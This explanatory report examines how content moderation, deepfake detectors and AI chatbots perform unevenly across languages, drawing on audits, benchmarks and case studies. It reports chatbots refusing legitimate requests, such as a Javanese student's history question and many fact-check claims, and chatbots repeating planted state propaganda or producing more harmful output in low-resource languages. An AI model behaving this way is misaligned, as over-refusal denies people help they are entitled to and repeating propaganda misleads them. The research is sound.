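| English | 58 | 26% | 0.11 | meaningful share |
| French | 181 | 20% | 0.31 | meaningful share |
| German | 74 | 16% | 0.12 | meaningful share |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 0.28 | almost none |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 0.21 | almost none |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 0.08 | almost none |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 0.08 | no staffing data |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 0.02 | no staffing data |

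Spanish and Portuguese did badly in the simulation because they had too few moderators, even though the software worked better for them than for English or German. Better detection alone would have done little for Spanish. Arabic lacked both moderators and good software. It would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to reach a similar reduction, so hiring alone would have been an expensive remedy.

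Triage kept the cost down, because the 11 percent of hateful tweets with the most early engagement received 80 percent of engagement with hate. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80 percent of exposure in English for about 1.3 percent of its annual revenue, and in all eight languages for 7.9 percent. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the cost for all eight falls to 2.6 percent. The languages with the weakest software account for much of the cost, so a company that wants the largest reduction in exposure for its money has a reason to neglect them.

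The simulation assumes that moderators make no mistakes and act before a tweet spreads further, which makes the results look better than they would be in practice. It also assumes three reviewers per tweet, which has the opposite effect. All eight languages are widely spoken and were chosen partly because researchers had already built hate speech datasets for them, so the audit provides no direct evidence about low-resource languages.

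### Staffing and actual removal

On X, 26 percent of hateful tweets in English disappeared, compared with 22 percent in Arabic. The share was lower still in German, one of the platform's best-staffed languages. These figures suggest that staffing did not make a large difference in practice, since a large effect should have produced a much wider gap between English and Arabic. Tonneau and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a tweet's language and how much being hateful raised its chance of disappearing.

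This result weakens the case for using moderator counts as a measure of protection, but the test was weak. With between 32 and 181 hateful tweets per language, it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 18 to 26 percentage points. A version with more controls, run on a third of the sample, did find differences between languages, as did a test of account suspensions. However, once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, neither test could identify which languages differed.

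The 22 percent figure for Arabic also overstates enforcement against hate. Twitter suspended 27 percent of all Arabic-language accounts in the sample, far more than in any other language, but only 12 percent of those that had posted hate. Hateful Arabic tweets were, if anything, less likely to disappear than comparable Arabic tweets without hate. Much of the 22 percent probably came from Twitter purging spam accounts or users deleting their own tweets.

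The most plausible explanation is that Twitter did so little about hate speech in any language that its extra English-speaking staff made no visible difference. The staffing data also date from a year after the tweets, when the company had changed owners and cut many jobs. In a risk calculation, the number of moderators is therefore best treated as a limit on what a platform could do, and the effect of that limit depends on whether the company tries to enforce the rule.

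Twitter did try harder with scams than with hate speech. In the same samples, 56 percent of 147 scam tweets were gone after five months. After adjusting for other characteristics of the tweets and accounts, Tonneau and colleagues found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, while for hate the difference was close to zero. Scams are also much closer to AI-enabled deception than hate speech is, since they defined scams as attempts to deceive people for financial or personal gain, including impersonation.

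Nearly all of the scam tweets that disappeared did so because Twitter suspended the account. Scam accounts often show machine-like behavior, which software can detect without understanding the language well. That may be why 36 of 42 Portuguese scam tweets had disappeared, compared with 20 of 39 in English, even though Portuguese moderation was much more thinly staffed. Location may matter more than language. In the country samples, where English was always the main language, 27 of 30 scam tweets from the United States had disappeared, but only 46 of 162 from India, Kenya and Nigeria. These numbers are small, a single spam network could account for many of the tweets, and the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a scam.

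The audit's results on hate speech apply to deception only by analogy, and they describe Twitter before 2023. A moderator who knows the language can usually recognise a call for violence from the words alone, but a post saying that polling stations have closed looks like an ordinary announcement, and the moderator has to find out whether it is true. A false claim from a real person's long-standing account lacks the signs that identify a spam account. Platforms may therefore find such claims harder to catch than hate speech or scams, particularly where their staff have no local contacts.

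### The first harmonised reports

Each platform reported in its own format until early 2026, when platforms published the first reports on a common template, covering the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the template as a way to compare platforms and check their figures against the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

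*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Under the template, platforms are meant to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, listing it with figures for 22 languages in one place and as reporting by country in another.

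Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, and much of Pinterest's content is images. Even so, figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A single figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it would not show whether the software fails in one of them.

The accuracy figures are difficult to interpret. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Facebook reported 52 percent recall overall, while YouTube reported 0.15 percent for ordinary users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. The gap between YouTube's two figures is so large that they may not measure the same thing.

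Platforms did report moderators by language, but these counts have problems too. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta reported that all of its moderators know English and that 4 percent work only in English. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators as "language-agnostic" without explanation. Anyone repeating the 2025 staffing study with these figures would first have to decide what each company meant by a moderator for a language.

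The EU's database has an optional field for the language of each moderated item. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of which is a social network, had filled it in.

Staffing has also changed since the studies collected their data. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, though none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Two years later, the total had fallen 41 percent to 3,738. Whether users lost protection depends on how well TikTok's software works in each language, which its figures by country do not show.

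### Languages outside the EU list

The reporting duty covers the EU's official languages. Some companies have volunteered information about others, such as Turkish and Arabic. But for most of the world's languages, outsiders do not know how many moderators a platform employs or how well its software performs.

Research on these languages therefore relies heavily on interviews and small surveys, which can reveal how moderation fails but not how often it does. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* draws on interviews with users, activists and people from technology companies about Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. For Tamil, Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* describes a survey of 147 frequent social media users and 17 interviews.

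*Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes how, in languages of the Global South, harmful posts stay up and badly designed systems remove harmless ones. Removing harmless posts can directly damage verification. Tonneau and colleagues found that software often mistakes posts that quote hate speech for hate speech. If software for detecting false claims makes the same mistake, it could remove a correction because the correction repeats the claim.

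Myanmar is the best-documented case of a platform entering a market without enough people who could read the local language. By the mid-2010s, Facebook was the main way many people there used the internet, and it carried a large amount of abuse and many false stories about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese. Software was a poor substitute, partly because many phones in the country used a non-standard encoding for Burmese text. In 2017 a military campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

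In November 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar. By then it had increased its number of Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100. The increase shows that a company can build capacity in a neglected language fairly quickly once it decides to, although Facebook did so after the violence. It does not show how much harm an earlier increase would have prevented, since the army and its supporters had other ways to spread their message.

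Myanmar's military seized power in 2021 and blocked Facebook, though many people still reach it through software that gets around the block. Meta cut back its moderation generally in 2025. Burmese is not an official EU language, so Meta does not have to disclose in the harmonised reports how many of its Burmese-speaking reviewers remain.

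## Deepfake detectors outside the conditions they were built for

A deepfake is AI-made media that imitates a real person, like the cloned voice in the invented case. A journalist who receives a suspect recording can run it through a deepfake detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file. Detectors can make checking much faster, but they work best on files similar to those their developers used to build them.

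### From a file to a verdict

Developers train a detector on a large set of files they know to be real or fake. The detector converts segments of a recording or frames of a video into numbers that describe features such as pitch or texture. It then adjusts itself until fakes get high scores and real files get low ones. The trained detector relies heavily on faint traces left by the generators, the programs that made the fakes.

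A detector combines its results for a file's segments or frames into one score, usually between 0 and 1, and compares that score with a threshold, often 0.5, to reach a verdict. It can therefore misclassify files because its scores do not separate real files from fakes, or because they do but the threshold is in the wrong place.

Researchers measure the quality of the scores by AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, which also depends on the threshold, so the two can differ greatly. In *XMAD-Bench*, Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on Romanian speech that was half real and half fake. Its AUC was 99.5 percent, but its accuracy was only 76 percent. With a better threshold, it would have got about 98 percent right, but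 a user would need Romanian recordings already known to be real or fake to find that threshold.

Changes in conditions can make a detector's scores less reliable, its threshold unsuitable, or both. A new generator leaves different traces, and compression by chat apps can hide traces the detector would otherwise recognise. An unfamiliar language, accent or skin tone can make a genuine file look unlike the genuine files in the training set, so the detector may flag it as fake.

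### Tests on fakes that people shared

Most tests of deepfake detectors use fakes that researchers made. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead used 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political media from social networks. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of only 75 percent on images and 74 percent on videos. Three detectors from a US defence research programme did worse, and one got 9 percent of images right.

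Commercial products did better on images, where four had an AUC above 94 percent. The best of the three commercial tools tested on video reached 78 percent. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scored 97 percent on images and 85 percent on videos. These tests took place in September 2025, and companies update their tools often.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the detectors work, because most of the test files were fake. Labeling every file fake would be correct for about 86 percent of the images and 82 percent of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial tools were more accurate than that on images, and none were on video. Hive Moderation had the highest video AUC of the commercial tools, but its accuracy was 45 percent because, at its standard threshold, it labeled two-thirds of the fake videos genuine.

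The set contained only 32 genuine images, too few to establish how often a tool flags a real photograph. Judging by the published rates, Reality Defender, the most accurate tool, flagged four of them. Another tool, Is It AI, flagged none of the 31 it seems to have processed, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 9 percent.

Lin and colleagues also counted memes, cartoons and simple edits as fake. Some detectors were never meant to catch these, so the broad definition explains part of the poor performance. Most of the material was American and in English, so the detectors struggled even in relatively favourable conditions. An earlier test found similarly poor performance. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on fakes that circulated in 2024, which would reduce a near-perfect detector to guessing.

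Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS have built a benchmark to deal with new generators that constantly appear. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 files, with only a few from each of many generators. They include 250 images from each of 43 image generators and 40,000 voice clips from 40 methods. Three-quarters of the voice clips have added noise or altered speed. Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026.

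The paper presents test files but no detector scores, so it provides no measured drop in performance to compare with the political study. Because the generated files are all fake and the voice clips use English transcripts, they can show how many fakes a detector misses, but not how often it flags genuine speech or how well it works on Khmer. A smaller set of real cases from WITNESS partly fills these gaps, and includes a category for files on which experts could not reach a conclusion because of low quality, heavy compression or gaps in language and context. The journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (2026), advises buyers not to judge commercial tools by the benchmark, because anyone can download the files and the researchers cannot stop developers from training on them.

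### How much language matters

Ciobanu and colleagues trained separate deepfake speech detectors for each of seven languages. The two types of detector in the table below were at least 99.7 percent accurate in every language when tested on new speakers but familiar generators. The table shows their accuracy after the researchers changed both the generators and the source of the genuine speech. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

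| Language | Detector based on wav2vec 2.0 | Detector based on Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75% | 53% |
| English | 70% | 91% |
| German | 95% | 73% |
| Mandarin | 71% | 77% |
| Romanian | 78% | 76% |
| Russian | 62% | 94% |
| Spanish | 95% | 71% |

No language is worst for both detectors, and English has no consistent advantage. The languages are hard to compare, though, because few generators support all seven, so the researchers had to use different generators for each. They isolated the effect of language better by training detectors on five of the languages and testing them on the other two, English and Mandarin. The wav2vec detector was still almost perfect with familiar generators, but its accuracy fell to 89 percent with new generators and sources.

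Other tests have found that language has a larger effect. In *SpeechFake* (2025), detectors trained on English and Chinese made more errors in other languages, particularly French and Hindi, even though their training data included speech from all the generators tested. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) covers six South and Southeast Asian languages and reports more errors the further a language was from those in the training data. French is not a low-resource language, so accuracy here depends on whether the developer included the language or a close relative in the training data.

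*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest comparison, a 2026 competition with speech in 96 languages. Real and fake speech counted equally in each system's score. The top five systems averaged 87 percent in the six languages with the most training clips and 82 percent in the 26 with the fewest. The winner scored 92 and 90 percent, so good design can remove most of the gap.

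Other conditions caused much larger failures. The top five systems caught only 73 percent of fakes from one unfamiliar generator on average. The fifth-placed system wrongly flagged 83 percent of the recordings from one source of genuine speech as fake.

Deepfake detectors can do better on small languages than on large ones. *DeepFense* (2026) reports that with one set of training data, German was the hardest of 23 languages and Maltese was among the easiest, probably because the fake Maltese voices kept obvious traces of synthesis. On Swahili, detectors had an error rate of about 15 percent with one family of speech models and 2 percent with two others. A Swahili newsroom's results might therefore depend on which product it bought, and an overall accuracy figure would not help it choose.

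Laboratory speech is also cleaner than the audio newsrooms receive. Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud*, found that leading detectors performed poorly on audio from real scams, and that adding noise and compression to the training data helped only modestly.

### TRIED and the cases behind it

WITNESS runs a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. *TRIED* (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection; anlen and Wojciak, 2025) uses cases from that service to develop six criteria for judging detectors. It is called a benchmark, but it is a checklist and gives no scores.

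| Criterion | What a good tool does | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world conditions | Copes with noisy, compressed or unusual files | Loud music hid evidence in a clip said to be of Georgia's president |
| Explanation | Gives reasons and limits along with a score | Poor recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela gave inconclusive results |
| Access | Is affordable and needs few technical skills | A voice tool required users to program in Python |
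| Fairness | Works across languages, skin tones and settings | Darker skin and compression hindered analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video |
| Durability | Gets regular updates, or its makers withdraw it | Some fact-checkers dropped a tool that failed them and never learned of later improvements |
| Fit with other methods | Supports a wider investigation | Analysts settled conflicting results on a Ukrainian soldier's photo partly by tracing related accounts |

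These cases came from people who needed specialist help, so they overrepresent difficult files and cannot be used to estimate how often detectors fail. They do show that newsrooms can lack three different things.

Some newsrooms have no access to good detectors. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a picture of the country's president with the drug trafficker El Chapo through free online detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original photo as manipulated. Experts with better tools reached a firm conclusion. A subsidised subscription to better tools might have been enough in this case.

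In other cases, even the experts' tools work badly, so free access to them would not have helped. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked clip from Cambodia that allegedly caught a former prime minister ordering a killing. Some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer. Experts also could not determine whether a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war was authentic, because the training data contained nothing like it. Some tools compensate for limited training data by comparing a voice or face with verified samples of the same person, but in Venezuela this failed for a local journalist who had too little public footage.

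There is also a shortage of people who can interpret the detectors' output. Fact-checkers frequently told WITNESS that confidence scores were hard to read. A score of 0.9 usually does not mean a 90 percent chance that the file is fake, although it looks as if it does. When a detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president before an election, WITNESS's experts caught the error, but a small newsroom might have published it.

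### When most alarms are wrong

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common fakes are among the files that people submit. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 files and 2 percent of them, or 20, are fake. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of fakes, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning that it passes 90 percent of genuine files. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes but also 98 of the 980 genuine files:

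share of alarms that are right = 18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

This detector is useful to a newsroom with a forensic expert, who can examine 116 files instead of 1,000 and miss only two fakes. A newsroom with nobody to consult might publish the detector's verdicts, and would then be wrong 100 times, mostly by calling genuine recordings fake. If it had no detector and treated every file as genuine, it would be wrong only 20 times.

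Counting errors this way treats them as equally bad, although one missed fake just before a vote could do more damage than many false alarms. False alarms also do harm, because a newsroom that calls a real video of police violence a deepfake misleads its readers about the event and gives them a reason to distrust its next correction.

The result changes quickly with the share of fakes. If half the submitted files were fake, 90 percent of alarms would be right. People tend to submit files they already find suspicious, so the share may be well above 2 percent, but a newsroom that cannot check its files independently cannot measure it. At 2 percent, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 50 genuine files for most of its alarms to be right. The political deepfake study contained too few genuine images to show whether any product meets that threshold.

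Running a second detector helps less than one might expect because detectors share some of their mistakes. If two such tools made their mistakes independently, 62 percent of the files that both flagged would be fake. In the speech competition, a majority vote among the top three systems did slightly worse than the winner alone. Phoning the person in the recording provides more independent evidence, and a newsroom can do it without an expert.

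### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate called a video of his own campaign speech a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd and a sign language interpreter from several camera angles. WITNESS's experts judged the video authentic but had trouble supporting that judgment, because proving that a file is unaltered is harder than pointing to an alteration.

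A weak detector makes it easier for a candidate to dismiss a genuine video as fake. If the candidate tries five free tools that each flag 10 percent of genuine files, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one flags the video. The candidate can then publish that result and ignore the others. In a real case, online detectors wrongly flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

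*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) provides the main experimental evidence that politicians can gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, and worked better than silence or an apology, but had little effect when participants had seen video of it. Video generators have improved greatly since then, so video may no longer protect as well against these claims.

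*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability, given what the audience knows, that a recording is fake. Better checks can reduce this probability. Suppose people believe that one in five recordings of politicians is fake. Without any check, the dividend is 20 percent. It falls to about 3 percent for a recording that has passed a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, but only to 14 percent if both figures are 60 percent.

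Cryptographic signatures, one form of provenance, reduce the dividend to zero for signed recordings, assuming that forgers cannot fake the signatures. But once most genuine recordings are signed, the dividend rises for unsigned ones. If three-quarters of genuine recordings were signed, the dividend would rise from 3 to 10 percent for an unsigned recording that passed the better detector, and from 14 to 40 percent for one that passed the weaker detector.

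The book describes this increase as a penalty for not signing. That is reasonable for a government press office, which can choose to sign its videos, but a bystander who films an official with an old phone may be unable to. If signing becomes normal in rich countries first, foreign editors and platforms may start to doubt genuine recordings from places where few people can sign them.

The dividend may be smaller where checking is weak, although the model implies that it is larger. People who have never heard of deepfakes may find the excuse absurd, and a politician has less to deny if no local outlet publishes the recording. No published study appears to have compared the dividend across places with different verification capacity. Researchers could repeat the American experiments in several such places and tell some participants that a trusted local outlet had confirmed the recording.

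## Language models as fact-checkers in different languages

Deepfake detectors examine files for signs of fakery, but many false claims appear in ordinary text, and a genuine recording can contain a false statement. Checking these claims requires comparing them with evidence. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. If they did it well in every language, regions with no professional fact-checkers might catch up with regions that have many.

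### The case for AI checkers

Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 110,000 checks a year from more than 400 organisations, or roughly 300 a day worldwide. A chatbot answers at any hour and reads many languages. The schoolteacher in the invented case had to wait until morning for an office in the capital. A chatbot with web access might have found the election law that evening, translated the passage that rules out late voting and drafted a message to her chat group.

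AI could also help the checkers a community already has. In the queue model, community B receives two claims a day and can complete three checks. If a language model halved the work in each check, B could complete six. Its average delay would fall from a day to six hours, and the share of the audience a claim reaches before correction would fall from 73 percent to 41 percent.

Models can also find evidence in one language and summarise it in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had come across conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

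NPR's own experiment supports this optimism. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, its reporters took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. Search is the right comparison for someone with no local fact-checker, who would otherwise probably use a search engine. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the results below them.

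All the questions were in English, though, and NewsGuard's staff had already checked every story.

### Where each step can fail

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer et al., 2026) describes a research competition that covers the main steps of a professional fact-check: deciding which claims deserve attention, looking for earlier checks of the same claim, gathering other evidence, reaching a verdict and writing an article that explains it. Each step can be harder in a low-resource language.

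Software that picks out claims has to interpret the post first. Voice messages need transcribing, and chat groups use slang and mixed languages that rarely appear in training data. A chatbot avoids this step because the user supplies the claim, but the user must already be suspicious of it.

Earlier checks save a lot of work when a rumour spreads from one language to another. If someone in Brazil has already checked a story about a vaccine, a model can reuse the result in a language with no fact-checkers. Earlier checks do not help with a claim that nobody has checked, such as one about polling stations in a single district.

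Better language skills help a model least with gathering evidence. A model can translate an election law from the national language, but it cannot retrieve a list of open polling stations that exists only in an office in the capital. Many low-resource languages have few news sites, and local governments where these languages are spoken may put little online. A reporter can telephone the office or visit the polling station, but a chatbot that searches the web can use only what other people have published.

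Models have more difficulty reaching verdicts on claims with numbers than on other claims, according to Struß and colleagues. To train better systems, the competition supplies 8,000 such claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish, but none in a low-resource language. The organisers plan to expand to low-resource languages.

The last step, writing the fact-checking article, is hard for AI even in English, the only language in which the competition tests it. Struß and colleagues report that AI-written articles are considerably worse than those by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence. A chatbot's answer also normally reaches only the person who asked, while a newsroom's denial can reach everyone who heard the voice message, including people who never doubted it.

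### Tests in dozens of languages

Saju and colleagues tested the verdict step by having five models judge 61,514 claims dating from 2007 to 2024. The claims were in 30 languages, ranging from English and Spanish to Sinhala, Assamese and Khmer. To build this set, the team combined an existing dataset with newer checks from recognised fact-checking organisations, removed claims that depended on a picture or video, and converted each organisation's ratings to a five-point scale from false to true.

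The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73 percent, but it declined to judge 43 percent of the claims. The accuracy figure must therefore cover only the claims it did judge, which means it judged about 42 percent of all claims correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was only 63 percent accurate but declined far less often, so by the same calculation it judged about 56 percent correctly. A cautious model may be safer for a newsroom that can check the remaining claims itself, but a refusal does not help someone who has nobody else to ask.

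Saju and colleagues found that the models' performance varied significantly between languages and was particularly weak in under-represented ones. All the models also made more mistakes on claims worded as facts, such as the voice message about closed polling stations, than on claims worded as opinions.

The dataset probably overstates how well the models perform in small languages. Professional fact-checkers had already checked every claim in it, and the researchers dropped any language with fewer than 100 claims. This filter is most likely to exclude the languages that most need an AI checker.

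Refusals can also depend on the language. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini questions in ten languages about the 2024 European and American elections. They looked for answers that a separate safety layer had blocked and found major inconsistencies between languages. A company can therefore block its chatbot's election answers in some languages but not others, perhaps unintentionally.

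*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 201,000 texts in 78 languages, 58 of them classed as low-resource. It mixes fact-checked human writing with news and social media posts that AI wrote, translated or edited. Detectors label each text real or fake. The researchers measured them by F1, which combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its flagged texts that are fake. F1 was up to 25.3 percent lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

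That figure is the largest drop, so the typical drop is smaller. The task also differs from fact-checking because the detector is given only the text and cannot look anything up. It can learn that false stories tend to use certain phrases or tactics, but a plainly worded lie about polling hours may contain neither. BLUFF therefore measures how well detectors recognise suspicious writing across languages, an ability that would be more useful for triage than for deciding whether a claim is true.

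### Current chatbots in English and Spanish

A more recent test allowed models to search the web. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six consumer models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions for each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were practical, such as whether a voter could vote by mail. The other five were designed to lead the model into accepting a false or misleading claim about that state's elections.

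The table shows the share of practical questions that each model answered accurately and completely.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Most of the difference came from omissions. Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones and usually had the main fact right, but they more often left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. Literal translation also caused some confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices. Outdated or false answers made up 18 percent of the Spanish total and 12 percent of the English.

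When asked leading questions, the models refuted the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and hardly ever endorsed it. They did best on specific claims of fraud in past elections, which journalists have covered and fact-checked extensively. They did worse on concerns that are harder to refute, such as voting by noncitizens, the security of voting machines, and ballot harvesting (one person collecting and returning other people's ballots). Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to new or very local falsehoods.

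The voice message in the invented case is this kind of falsehood. A model would need to know the current local rules to check it, so its performance would probably be closer to the results for practical questions than to the 89 percent.

Retrieval made a large difference. When models cited no source for a practical question, only a third of their answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Old material could mislead nearly all the models at once. A temporary law had changed the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature, and five of the six models gave an outdated one. The United States has many election offices and newsrooms, so such errors are likely to be more common in regions with fewer official pages.

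The researchers asked each question only once and chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the scores should not be read as national averages. Stricter marking also produces worse results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from four chatbots.

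Spanish is also one of the best-resourced languages. De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar problems in other languages but did not test any.

### When propaganda is the easiest thing to find

A model that searches for evidence may find planted material. Researchers call a topic with little reliable information a data void. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) describes chatbots absorbing and amplifying falsehoods seeded by Russia, China and Iran. A propagandist who publishes many articles about an obscure subject has little competition in search results, and a chatbot may treat agreement among those articles as confirmation.

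The best direct comparison of languages is between Mandarin and English. For NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims. In reply to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the false claim 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. For example, when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

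Each chatbot received only 20 such questions in each language, so the results for individual chatbots are imprecise. Meta's rise from 10 to 25 percent, for instance, means five answers instead of two. Three chatbots did worse in English than in Mandarin.

The subject of the claim mattered more than the language. Across both languages, chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan 35 percent of the time and falsehoods about the West 20 percent of the time. Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state media dominate the available sources on Taiwan because foreign media report little of its local news. An English speaker who asks about an under-reported place can therefore get a worse answer than a Mandarin speaker who asks about a well-reported one.

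Mandarin has an enormous amount of text, so this evidence is about state control of information rather than low-resource languages. But state control and a shortage of text can have similar effects. According to NPR, University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack and his co-writers found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In a small language, a modest number of planted articles might create that imbalance. How often this already happens is unknown, because the audits have concentrated on large languages.

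Propaganda can also enter a model through its training data. A May 2026 study in *Nature*, which Lin and Blachez cite, examined a widely used open training dataset. Almost a quarter of its content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with state-coordinated phrasing. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Blocking propaganda sites from a chatbot's search results would not remove this influence.

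In Forum AI's study, chatbots cited state-controlled outlets in 35 percent of their answers on foreign policy, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). NPR found that AI answers and ordinary search results pointed to such sites at largely similar rates, so this reliance on state media is not entirely new.

Reliable information on a new claim can also be briefly missing in a place with plenty of news coverage. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. AI tools made by Google and Microsoft passed on some of its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In a Texas Senate race, reporters will usually supply the missing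 information fairly soon. But if nobody covers a district in its own language, a false story may remain the main source on its subject for as long as people ask about it.

Publishing a correction does not always fix chatbots' answers. The British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on those claims.

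### The Dual Curse

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (2026) that AI systems are both less safe and less useful for speakers of low-resource languages. The first "curse" is that models produce harmful content more readily in these languages. The second is that they follow instructions less well and refuse more legitimate requests. In one of the paper's examples, a model declines to answer a student who asks in Javanese about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia, but gives an English speaker a thoughtful answer.

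If this is right, AI widens the gap between communities from both sides. Attackers face weaker refusals, and local checkers have a poorer assistant.

The paper reports that harmful output rose from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages, while instruction-following fell by 20 percentage points to about 80 percent. It attributes these results to how developers train models to behave. A reward model learns from examples which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to adjust the main model. In low-resource languages, reward models picked the better answer only 49 to 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, so training on their scores teaches the main model almost nothing. Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers must build safety into the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and let affected communities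 help define harm.

The evidence for the size of the problem is thin. The main figures come largely from one 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 in 19 languages. Lucas and colleagues open their paper by describing how GPT-5 behaves, but they cite the same study, which came out before GPT-5 existed. To their credit, they ask for independent replication. They also found that only 18 of the 207 safety studies they reviewed had seriously evaluated low-resource languages, so there is little other evidence to compare with Shen's.

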